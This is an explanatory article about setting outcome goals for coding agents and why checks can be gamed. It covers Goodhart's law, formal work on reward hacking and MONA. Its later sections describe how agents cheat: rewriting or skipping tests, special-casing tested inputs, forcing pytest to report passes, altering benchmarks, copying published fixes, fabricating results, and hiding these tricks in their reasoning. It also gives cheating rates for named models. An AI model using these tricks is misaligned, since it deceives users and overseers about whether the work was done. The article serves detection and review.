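# Writing goals for coding agents that are hard to game

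## From step-by-step instructions to stated outcomes

A coding agent is a language model (a program that takes in text and produces text) running in a loop with tools, so it can read and edit files, run commands and act on the results. A user can dictate the steps or set an outcome goal, where the user states what must be true at the end and the agent decides how to achieve it. Since the spring of 2026, two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, have had a command for outcome goals. The user types `/goal` followed by a condition, and the agent keeps working, for hours if necessary, until the condition holds.

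To decide whether the goal has been met, a person or program has to run or read a check, such as a set of tests, a speed measurement or a reviewer's verdict. A check covers only part of what the person who set the goal wanted, so an agent can pass it and still leave the job undone. Programmers and researchers call this gaming, and the risk grows as people hand over more of the work.

### What a coding agent does in one turn

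A language model can't read or edit files on its own. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and enforces permissions. OpenAI's *Prompting*, the manual page on giving Codex instructions, says that Codex calls the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as file reads, file edits and other tool calls, and repeats until the task is complete or the user cancels.

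Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of 50 or more, but the site charges for shipping when a customer spends exactly 50. The owner pastes the customer's complaint into the agent and asks for a fix. The harness sends the complaint to the model along with a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request to search the project for "shipping", and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. The model then outputs a request to read `shipping.py`, and the harness returns the file's text, which includes the line `if order.total > 50`. The model outputs an edit that replaces `>` with `>=`, and the harness writes it to disk. Next, the model outputs a request to run the project's tests, and the harness runs them and returns the printout. If the printout lists two failures in a file that the agent hasn't opened yet, the agent repeats the cycle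 of reading, editing, running the tests and observing the results. When the model outputs a message with no tool request in it, the harness hands control back to the owner. This whole process, from the owner's request to the return of control, is called a turn.

The model works only from this growing conversation, which must fit inside the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can take in at once. When a long task is about to exceed that limit, Codex summarises what seems relevant and discards the rest, which OpenAI calls compacting the conversation. An agent that has been running overnight is therefore working partly from a summary of its earlier work.

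### What it means for tests to pass

Most checks on code are automated tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs some other piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. For the shop it might look like this:

```python
def test_order_of_exactly_fifty_ships_free():
    order = Order(total=50)
    assert shipping_cost(order) == 0
```

The first line names the test, the second creates a sample order, and the last asserts that its shipping cost is zero. If `shipping_cost` returns any other number, the test fails. The test fails with the original `>` in the code and passes with `>=`.

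A project may group hundreds or thousands of tests into a suite, which passes when every test in it passes. When the program that runs the tests finishes, it returns a number to the operating system, with zero meaning success, so other software can read the result without parsing English. This is why Anthropic's documentation for `/goal` gives "npm test exits 0" as an example of a checkable condition (npm is a tool that JavaScript projects use to run tests, among other things).

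A passing test suite shows only that the code gave the answers someone thought were right on the inputs they thought to test. The test above tries a single order total, so a `shipping_cost` function that returned zero for every order, even small ones, would also pass, and the shop would lose money on each parcel.

It also matters whether the agent can see the tests. Visible tests are those the agent can read or run while it works. Held-out tests cover the same requirements, but the agent never sees them. The shop's owner might hold out a test that checks that an order of 49.99 is charged for shipping, and run it only after the agent has stopped. An agent can fit its code to the visible tests, intentionally or not, but for the held-out test it has only the requirement to work from.

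### The same job ordered both ways

Here is the shipping fix as a list of steps:

> Open `shipping.py`. In `shipping_cost`, find the line that compares the order total with 50 and change `>` to `>=`. Run `tests/test_shipping.py` and show me the output.

And here it is as an outcome goal:

> Orders of 50 or more ship free, and smaller orders pay the usual rate. The full test suite passes, including a new test for an order of exactly 50. Don't change any existing test.

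Whoever writes the step list must already know which file, function and line cause the bug, and must be right that nothing else causes it. If the checkout page has its own copy of the rule, the agent will make the edit as told, the customer will still pay for shipping, and the owner will have to write another step.

Whoever writes the outcome goal doesn't need to know any of that. They need to know what the shop should charge at 50 and on either side of it, what would show that it charges those amounts, and what the agent must leave unchanged. That is often harder to state than it sounds, and errors in it are harder to spot. A wrong step usually leaves the bug visible, but an agent can meet a wrong condition and report success.

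The boundary between step-by-step instructions and stated outcomes is blurry. One of OpenAI's examples of an ordinary prompt asks Codex to add a `--json` option to a command-line program, which already leaves the programming to the agent. A goal differs in how long it stays in force. *Using Goals in Codex*, OpenAI's guide to the feature, describes a prompt as "do this next thing" and a goal as "keep working until this outcome is true". Its running example is to bring a checkout service's p95 latency (the time within which 95% of requests finish) below 120 milliseconds on a benchmark while the correctness tests keep passing. Nobody could write out the steps in advance, because the next thing to try depends on the last measurement. An agent that cut the figure from 180 to 135 might well stop and report good progress in an ordinary session, but under the goal it has to keep working.

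Anthropic suggests similar jobs for Claude Code, such as moving a module to a new API until everything that calls it compiles and the tests pass, or splitting up a large file until every piece is under a size limit. These jobs are long, and a machine can check when they are finished. OpenAI advises against setting a goal for a one-line edit or a short code review, where an ordinary prompt works better, or setting one with a vague end condition such as "make this better". By that advice, the shipping fix is too small for a goal unless the owner doesn't know where the bug is.

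Google uses the word "goal" more broadly than Codex or Claude Code, where the user states at the start what counts as finished. Its example is "Strengthen sandbox execution reliability", an aspiration behind a cluster of separate bug reports. The agent has to work out what matters, what evidence supports it and whether to interrupt the developer. Google's researchers write that no benchmark yet exists for goals in this sense, and they have started to build one from 705 bugs in the company's own code.

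### From a shell loop to a built-in command

The goal commands grew out of a one-line script. Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, named the technique after a dim but cheerful boy in *The Simpsons* and gave it in full:

```bash
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line feeds a file of instructions to the agent, waits for the agent to finish, and repeats this forever. Each pass starts with an empty conversation, so the project's memory has to be kept in its files, namely a folder of specifications and a to-do list in order of priority. Huntley instructed the agent to study both, choose the most important item and do only that one. He was using the loop to build a new programming language, CURSED.

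The chronology comes from *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026), written for HumanLayer, which makes tools for coding agents. Huntley showed the loop to a meetup of about 15 people in June 2025 and published it in July. It went viral in the last weeks of that year, and Anthropic released an official plugin for it in December. Dex presents the technique as an example of "declarative specifications over imperative instructions", which are programmers' terms for stating an outcome rather than listing steps.

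A loop that never stops will pile up bad code unless something rejects it. Huntley calls this backpressure, and it can come from a compiler, a test, a security scanner or any other tool that rejects invalid work before the next pass builds on it. In Huntley's account, writing code had become easy, and the hard part was making sure it was the right code. He had already run into a limit of the method, because the model tended to write placeholders, which compile, instead of working features. He ended up forbidding placeholders in capital letters, but the model still sometimes wrote them.

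OpenAI added its own loop to Codex on 30 April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described it that day as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. Codex stops when it evaluates the goal as complete or has used up its token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models process and companies bill for). At first, users had to switch the feature on. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.133.0 Release Guide*, the release that turned goals on by default came out on 21 May. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that the mode now worked in the desktop app and the editor extension as well as on the command line.

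Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) introduced `/goal` for Claude Code with the example "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean" (a lint step scans code for style problems and likely mistakes). After every turn, a separate, faster model checks whether the condition holds. In Codex, by contrast, the model that does the work also marks the goal complete.

Both companies added features that a shell loop lacks, such as a way to pause and resume, but they dropped the loop's fresh context windows. A Codex or Claude Code goal belongs to a single continuing conversation. Dex had complained that the December plugin missed the point of the technique, which in his view was to split the work into small pieces and give each one its own context window, and the same complaint applies to the goal commands. PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026), an overview for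 working programmers, warns that an agent running for hours collects stale context and drifts from its goal.

Claude Code's command still worked in much the same way in late November 2026. Most of the August changes in Anthropic's changelog (2026) deal with stalled runs. For example, Claude now checks background tasks that have kept a goal waiting for 30 minutes, and a goal clears automatically when a turn fails with an error such as an exhausted credit balance. The change that matters most for the quality of goals is that Claude can now propose a completion condition, which the user accepts or declines. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.227* (2026), an independent release log, dates this change to 10 August. For Codex, Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party collection, shows no change to goals between the end of October and 18 November.

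OpenAI similarly recommends having Codex draft the goal from a plain description, after which the user tightens the success condition. This saves effort and may well produce better wording than a hurried human would. But the agent is then drafting the standard for its own work, so a user who accepts the draft unread gives up their only remaining task, which is to make sure that standard is strict enough.

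### Why the check carries so much weight

Part of the appeal of a goal is that the developer doesn't have to sit there. PHP Architect describes an ordinary session as a loop in which the developer writes a prompt, reads the response, decides what to ask next, and repeats. The work stops whenever the developer steps away. With a goal, software prompts the agent to continue. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends thinking of the command as "a background task you don't need to monitor", since Codex can work on its own for many hours.

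An agent can write more code in several hours than most people will read. Dex once spent about an hour, half of it with an engineer who knew the field, writing coding standards for a messy web interface, then set an agent running in a loop to make the code match them. Six hours later the agent claimed to be finished. The team mostly liked the result, but other people's changes to the same files soon conflicted with it, and nobody merged it. Dex now runs such loops once a night and merges one small change at a time, to avoid waking up to 50 refactorings at once.

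On another occasion he wrote half a page about a to-do app, then had one loop turn it into specifications and another build the app from them. He didn't really read the specifications, and he didn't read the code. The app was bad, and when he went back to the specifications he found them "way off base". In both cases, things went wrong because the agent built what the documents described and no one had compared the documents with what he wanted. Two stories from one developer are little evidence of how often this happens.

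A programmer who reads a change knows things that aren't written down. She remembers what the change was for, and she'd notice free shipping on every order even if no test mentioned it. Without such a reader, only the written instructions are left, so an error in them can survive for a long time. Huntley was a month into building CURSED before he noticed that his specification defined the same keyword for two conflicting purposes. By then, the agent had wasted a lot of work because of the error.

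Huntley also describes watching the agent's output as it streamed past and adjusting the instructions whenever he saw a pattern of bad behaviour. OpenAI's advice to leave a goal unmonitored is sound only if the check would catch the kinds of problems he spotted by eye.

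## Why passing a check is not the same as reaching the goal

A test suite is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. Code that passes the tests usually does what that person wants, or nobody would bother writing tests. The theory of how a proxy and a goal diverge is older than coding agents, and much of it comes from economics and software testing.

### Someone has to know the right answer

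In software testing, an oracle is whatever is used to decide whether a program's output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. In the shop's test for an order of exactly 50, the oracle is the line asserting that shipping costs zero. A computer can run that line, but a person who knew what the shop had promised chose the zero. If the shop had promised free shipping only on orders over 50, the same test would be wrong, and an agent that made it pass would break a working program.

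An agent that writes its own tests has to decide what the expected answers are. If it works them out from the user's request, any misreading of the request ends up in both the code and the test, so the test still passes. If it runs the code and copies the output into the test, the test passes even if the code is wrong. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) reviews attempts to automate this part of testing. Barr and colleagues point out that where automation falls short, a human has to decide whether the behaviour is correct.

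When nobody knows a program's exact correct output, testers can partly get around the problem by checking how the output changes when the input changes. For example, adding an item to a basket should never turn free shipping into paid shipping, and a test can check that without knowing the right charge for any basket. But somebody still has to know that this relation should hold, and a program that wrongly ships everything free would also pass the test.

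Even if every test judges the program's output correctly, a finite set of tests leaves most of the program's behaviour unchecked. Suppose a program decides which orders ship free based on their totals, which run from 0.00 to 999.99. There are 100,000 possible totals and therefore 2^100,000 possible rules. Three tests fix the answer for three different totals, so 2^99,997 rules still pass. A thousand such tests would leave 2^99,000.

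Testing works anyway because nearly all of those rules are absurd, and a programmer trying to implement the shop's promise would never write them. Someone who sets out to write a single threshold has only a few ways to get it wrong, and a test on each side of 50 catches most of them. Tests offer less protection when the code comes from a search for anything that passes them.

### When a better score means a worse program

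Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that can mislead such a search. Their setting is reinforcement learning, a kind of training that adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a higher score, or reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the reward that a policy π earns on average under the true aim, and J₂(π) for what it earns under the proxy. The two are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains a pair π and π′ with

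J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, π scores better than the other policy on the proxy but does worse on the true aim. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy can give a good policy and a bad one the same score, but it never ranks the bad one higher.

Three versions of the shipping code can represent the policies. Suppose 600 of the shop's last 1,000 orders came to less than 50, 10 to exactly 50, and 390 to more. The agent can see two tests, which check that orders of 50 and 80 ship free. The owner could add a third, which checks that an order of 49.99 is charged for shipping.

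| Program | Score on two tests | Score on three tests | Orders charged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: free above 50 (the original bug) | 1 | 2 | 990 |
| B: always free | 2 | 2 | 400 |
| C: free at 50 and above | 2 | 3 | 1,000 |

With two tests the proxy is hackable, because switching from A to B raises the score from 1 to 2 but cuts the number of correct charges from 990 to 400. With three tests, A and B tie and C scores highest, so no switch among these three programs can raise the score and reduce the number of correct charges. Adding a fourth program can make the proxy hackable again. Program D, which ships orders of exactly 50 and exactly 80 free and charges shipping on all others, passes all three tests. If none of the larger orders came to exactly 80, D charges only 610 orders correctly, so switching from A to D raises the score but makes the program worse.

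The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues concerns much larger sets of policies. It assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that it includes some policy along with every small adjustment to that policy's probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on the set and neither is constant on it, they must rank all its policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract leaves out the case of identical rankings and says that one of the two must be constant.) No proxy on such a set can therefore be both simpler than the true aim and safe to optimise.

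The table shows why. A model doesn't produce the same program every time, so one agent might always deliver A while another delivers B half the time and C half the time. The first scores 2 on the three tests and the second averages 2.5, but the first gets 990 charges right and the second averages only 700. The three-test suite was unhackable for choosing among three finished programs, but it becomes hackable once the candidates include mixtures of them. In general, average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Unless two linear functions rise in exactly the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other, and an open set always has room for that step. Considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets contain open sets.

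If the set of policies is finite, though, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in that proof and added the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies, for example, always lie on one line, and any proxy that distinguishes between the two either matches the true ranking or reverses it. An owner can't learn from either version of the theorem whether their own test suite is unhackable.

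None of this proves that agents will cheat. Hackability is, in the paper's words, "far from a guarantee of hacking". The paper's definition counts every misranked pair, including pairs that no search would come across, and a proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable because a robot might neglect the dishes and solve climate change. It also treats a trivial misranking the same as a disastrous one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) starts instead from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates its definition, hacking occurs when the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. This is closer to what a user cares about, which is whether optimising for the check left them worse off than ordinary work would have.

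The definition of hackability also applies to a single delegated job, because an agent that repeatedly edits code and runs the tests is searching for a program with a higher score. The theorem about open sets applies mainly to training, where a company adjusts the model's probabilities in small steps. A user who sets a goal doesn't change those probabilities and gets one program rather than an average.

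A useful rule for that user comes from the paper's toy example, a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. Leaving things out of a goal is safe, in the formal sense, if everything left out matters no more in total than any one thing that stays in. Asking the robot to clean only the attic and the bedroom is therefore safe. Asking it to clean only the attic is not, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. Few test suites would satisfy this rule, because they often don't check for loss of customers' data, which matters more than most of the behaviour they test.

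### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind it, and each has a familiar form in programming.

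Regressional Goodhart occurs when choosing the option with the best measurement also favors lucky measurement errors. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of the checkout code and keeps the one that runs fastest on a benchmark. Each measurement combines the version's real speed with noise, such as whatever else the machine was doing at that moment, so the winner is probably both fast and lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G the goal, and hold that no inexact measure can avoid the effect. If the real speeds and the noise both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, a version that measures 12 milliseconds better than average is, on average, only about 6 better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this seems to be the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right correction. For a benchmark, an even simpler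 correction is to run the winner again and use the second measurement.

In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not outside it. A team might notice that its 40-line functions have fewer bugs than its 200-line ones and ask an agent to make functions as short as possible. The agent produces thousands of two-line functions that call one another, and nobody can follow the program. The team's observation was correct, but it came from code that people had written without trying to minimise anything. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal Goodhart harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart, because the behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

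Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes a measure directly without advancing the goal. Careful teams tend to write code with few bugs, and they also tend to have high test coverage (the share of a program's lines that run during its tests). An agent told to raise coverage to 95% can write tests that call every function and assert nothing. This raises coverage without removing bugs, because the teams' care was producing both the high coverage and the good code. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. If informative answers tend to be longer, a model that learns to score answers may reward length, and choosing answers by that score then yields longer answers that are no better.

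Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The coding equivalent is an agent that is told to close 50 bug reports and opens 40 trivial ones so it can close them. An agent that changes the expected answer in a failing test also belongs here because the user chose the measure and the agent tampered with it, though the case resembles causal Goodhart in that the agent sets the measure directly. In 2022, *Scaling Laws* excluded adversarial effects from its predictions on the grounds that the models it studied weren't powerful enough to produce them. Researchers have since caught coding agents tampering with their checks.

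El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning the rare, large errors in the measure, and that long tails make harm more likely. Ordinary timing noise on a benchmark has a fairly short tail. A program that recognises the benchmark's input and returns a stored answer is a very large error, because it scores superbly but has no value. The harder an agent searches, the more likely it is to find such a program.

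All four effects can occur within one job, because each requires only selecting on the measure or interfering with it. The regressional effect gets worse with every extra attempt, even if the agent is honest. The adversarial effect depends much more on what the model learned before the job.

### Rewarding the part that can be measured

If a boss measures only half of a job, the worker will probably do only that half. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled this mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, and opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever was on the test. The model supports the opponents under some conditions, which are explicit in the model.

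Suppose a freelance programmer is happy to work 10 hours for a flat fee and divide them however the client asks. Some hours go into making the tests pass, which the client can measure. The rest go into handling errors that the tests don't cover, which the client can't measure. Let the job's value be the hours spent on tests multiplied by the hours spent on error handling, so that neither kind of work is worth anything without the other. The client asks for 5 hours of each and gets a value of 25. Now the client adds a bonus for each test that passes. The programmer works 12 hours and spends them all on the tests, because error handling earns nothing extra. The client pays more than before, and the job's value falls to 12 × 0 = 0.

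That is the reasoning behind their first proposition. If the two kinds of work draw on the same pool of effort, and the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured kind, then among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a rate for measured results, the best one pays only the fixed sum.

When the two kinds of work compete only partly, and the measurement is exact, their formula for the best bonus per hour of measured work reduces to

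bonus = B₁ − d × B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more hour of measured and unmeasured work, and d is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If both are worth 100 an hour and each measured hour displaces half an hour of the other kind, the best bonus is 50. If the unmeasured work is worth 300 an hour, the bonus comes out at minus 50, and the client would do best to discourage the measured work. Sometimes one kind of work makes the other easier, as when writing tests helps a programmer understand the code. Then d is negative and the bonus should go up. Noise in the measurement shrinks the bonus further if the worker dislikes risk.

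Holmstrom and Milgrom also look at remedies other than pay. An employer who can't measure a task can restrict the activities that compete with it, which the paper treats as a substitute for incentives. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A footnote describes a case of cheating rather than neglect, in which a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

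The model is about people, and some of it doesn't apply well to coding agents. A coding agent earns no wage and gives up no free time to work. The closest thing it has to a bonus is the reward in training, and a company that rewards an agent only for passing tests does nothing to teach it the habits that tests don't measure. The argument is weaker within a single job, but it still applies. The agent has a limited number of tokens and a limited context window, and it may well use both on the tests if the stated condition mentions nothing else. The flat fee works in the model because the programmer does decent work without a bonus. Whether a coding agent does decent work on things its goal doesn't mention depends on its training, which the user can't change.

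### Judging the steps instead

Because results are so easy to mismeasure, one might judge the work itself instead. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun from the research organisation Ought, makes that case for machine learning in general. It places systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each step. At the other, training adjusts the whole system to improve the final result. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the parts, without having watched earlier telescopes succeed or fail. Programmers likewise trust an algorithm partly because they can reason about what each line does.

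The essay gives two reasons to prefer supervising the process. It works where nobody can observe the outcome in time, as with a forecast for 30 years ahead, and it leaves no outcome measure for the system to game. The essay acknowledges that outcome-based training tends to win, and that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced the early structured systems because they performed much better.

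There is some evidence that supervising steps can also improve performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that a model trained to score solutions was much more reliable when it learned from feedback on their steps. OpenAI said it didn't know how far the result would generalise beyond mathematics.

A test closer to coding comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind. *Thoughts on process based supervision* treats MONA as a newer name for the same idea and traces it back to the researcher Paul Christiano. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so a model can learn to set up a trick now and collect the reward later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that link. It trains the model to choose the action that maximises

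immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens.

In the coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote 10 tests for a small programming problem. A second model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of its own tests that passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward but did poorly on held-out tests. Under MONA, with the same feedback, it earned a lower reward but did better on the held-out tests. These results are averages over ten training runs of each kind. The setup was somewhat artificial. To leave room for improvement,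 the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, and they think this affected what it learned.

MONA blocks only tricks that need more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their model could still have written code, in a single step, that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. They also found that the approval has to stay independent of results. In a separate task about loan applications, the gaming came back when they based the approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the job.

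The main objection to MONA is that an overseer can approve only what the overseer understands. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, the 37th of their second game, that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, and in January 2025 they judged the method probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. Limiting an agent to plans its overseer understands rules out excellent surprises as well as harmful ones. The limit is less strict than it sounds, because an overseer can recognise a good plan without being able to invent it. A dictated list of steps is the most restrictive, because it contains only what its author thought of.

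MONA and OpenAI's result both concern training, so a user delegating a job can't apply either. The user can instead read the agent's plan and judge it before any results exist. For the shipping fix, the user would then catch a program that ships everything free. This works less well for a job like cutting the checkout service's response time, because neither the user nor the agent knows whether a change will help until they run the benchmark.

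## How agents cheat on the check

An agent can make the shop's tests pass without fixing the shop. It can change the tests, write code that recognises the tested inputs, interfere with the program that runs the tests, copy somebody else's fix, or report results it never obtained. Researchers have caught coding agents doing all of these, and a reviewer has to look in a different place for each.

### Changing or weakening the tests

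The crudest method is to edit the test. If the agent changes the expected charge for an order of exactly 50 from zero to the usual rate, the buggy code passes. The agent can also delete the assertion, widen the range of answers the test accepts, mark the test as skipped, or regenerate a snapshot (a stored copy of earlier output that a test compares with new output).

These edits show up in the diff, the list of lines the agent added and removed, so it makes sense to read the changes to test files first. A skipped test is easier to miss because the suite still passes, but fewer tests will run than before the job.

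An agent can have a legitimate reason to edit a test. If the shop raises its threshold to 60, the test for an order of 50 has to change. The edit is suspicious when nothing in the request explains the new expected answer.

### Special-casing the tested inputs

Program D in the previous section ships orders of exactly 50 and exactly 80 free because the tests use those totals. In real code, special-casing is usually a condition that contains a test's sample data, a table of stored answers, or a branch that runs only under test. A reader can look for constants that aren't in the requirements, such as the 80, and then try a nearby input, such as an order of 81, which exposes the special-casing in D.

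In other cases, it is harder to tell whether the agent cheated. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team on training coding agents, describes an agent repairing Carbon, a date-handling library. The agent saw that the visible tests set certain conversion factors to their defaults and expected calendar arithmetic, so it wrote a branch that depends on whether the factors are the defaults. Programmers often read tests to learn what code should do, so using them this way isn't necessarily cheating. Passing the tests doesn't show whether the branch is right for every user or only for the tested cases.

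### Interfering with the scorer

The program that runs the tests often runs in the same environment as the agent's code, so the code can affect it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studies three ways of exploiting this in pytest, a popular Python test runner. The agent's code can end the run with the exit code for success before the runner has recorded a failure. It can return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeds. Or the agent can add a settings file that makes the runner report failures as passes.

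These changes are fairly easy to spot because they have nothing to do with shipping charges. A fix for a pricing bug rarely needs new test settings, longer time limits or different versions of other software. A test run that ends without its usual summary is also a bad sign. Hu and colleagues also called each program directly, outside the test runner, and compared its answers with the expected ones. They counted a program as cheating if it contained one of the three tricks, passed under the runner and failed when they called it directly.

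When the goal is speed, an agent can also tamper with how speed is measured. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) quotes an agent that was supposed to make a program faster. The agent reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speedup without making the code much faster, and that this was simpler than rewriting the algorithm. An owner who wants the checkout service below 120 milliseconds should therefore check for changes to the benchmark as well as to the service.

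### Looking up an existing answer

Many benchmarks for coding agents, including the SWE-bench family, use real bugs that open-source programmers have already fixed. The agent gets the project as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. But the original fix is still on the public web, and sometimes in the project's version history.

Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding models, used a model to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at the maximum effort setting (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). The auditing model had access to the problem and everything the agent did, but not to whether the run passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. It found the fix on the web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%.

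Cursor then removed the history, blocked most web access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. If Opus had been unable to fix any of the bugs whose answers it retrieved, its score would have dropped by about 55 points instead of 14. So it could probably have fixed around three quarters of those bugs without looking up the answers.

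A copied fix may be flawless, so a reader may find nothing wrong with it. A patch that matches the published one nearly word for word is a clue, but the record of what the agent searched for and opened is better evidence. That record doesn't show when an agent recalls a fix from its training data, because recall involves no search. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) found three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) taking fixes from memory in this way, as well as from project history and published code.

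For a user who only wants the bug fixed, a copied fix may be the best result, provided the licence allows it. Copying counts as cheating when the purpose is to measure or train the agent's ability. The user might still object to the agent searching the whole computer for a fix, because the agent may come across passwords and other people's code.

### Reporting results that the agent never obtained

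One of Thaman's tasks asks the agent to prepare data, select features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission and saw that it looked only for a model file and three accuracy figures. The agent made up plausible figures and saved them with an empty model file. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

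If an agent submits an empty file, a reader has to open it to discover the cheating. To check a number in a report, the reader can look in the agent's record for the run that produced it, or repeat the measurement.

This also happens in ordinary work. The research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the monitoring of their work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Transluce found high rates of both, and that nearly 2% of the transcripts contained something flagrant or highly consequential.

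You can't reliably detect these tricks by reading the agent's own explanation. In the cheating runs where Thaman could see the model's reasoning, 72% included an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient, and the rest included none. Hu and colleagues trained four models on an exploitable test runner. In the reasoning they wrote alongside the code, two of the models hid or disguised about 30% of their cheating, and the other two nearly all of it.

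### How often agents cheat

Thaman's benchmark measures how often agents take a shortcut when an honest solution is available. It has four families of jobs: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps. The agent has 15 minutes per task in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) without internet access, and its instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring.

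A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the correct answer. A separate check uses fixed rules to find shortcuts in the log of the agent's actions and classify them into six categories. These largely match the kinds described above, but also include exploiting a sloppy format check and crashing the grader. Because the two checks are separate, a run can count as both correct and cheating. In one such run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. It found a folder belonging to the grader and copied the finished list from it in two steps, while the honest route takes about eight.

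Thaman ran 13 models on standard tasks and on harder versions, which had more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks but offered the same shortcuts. These are eight of them:

| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
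| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The most common kind of cheating, at 31%, was skipping required steps or fabricating their results. Agents also cheated more when they had to complete several steps in a row, and the rate rose sharply at five. The fifth step is the first one the agent can't check for itself, because the grader judges it on data the agent can't see.

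The small differences in the table mean little. Ten instances of six steps give 60 observations per family, so one cheating run would give a rate of 1.7%. Yet the paper lists rates as low as 0.3% for a single family and doesn't explain how it got them. Rates below 1% are best read as close to zero. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be noise.

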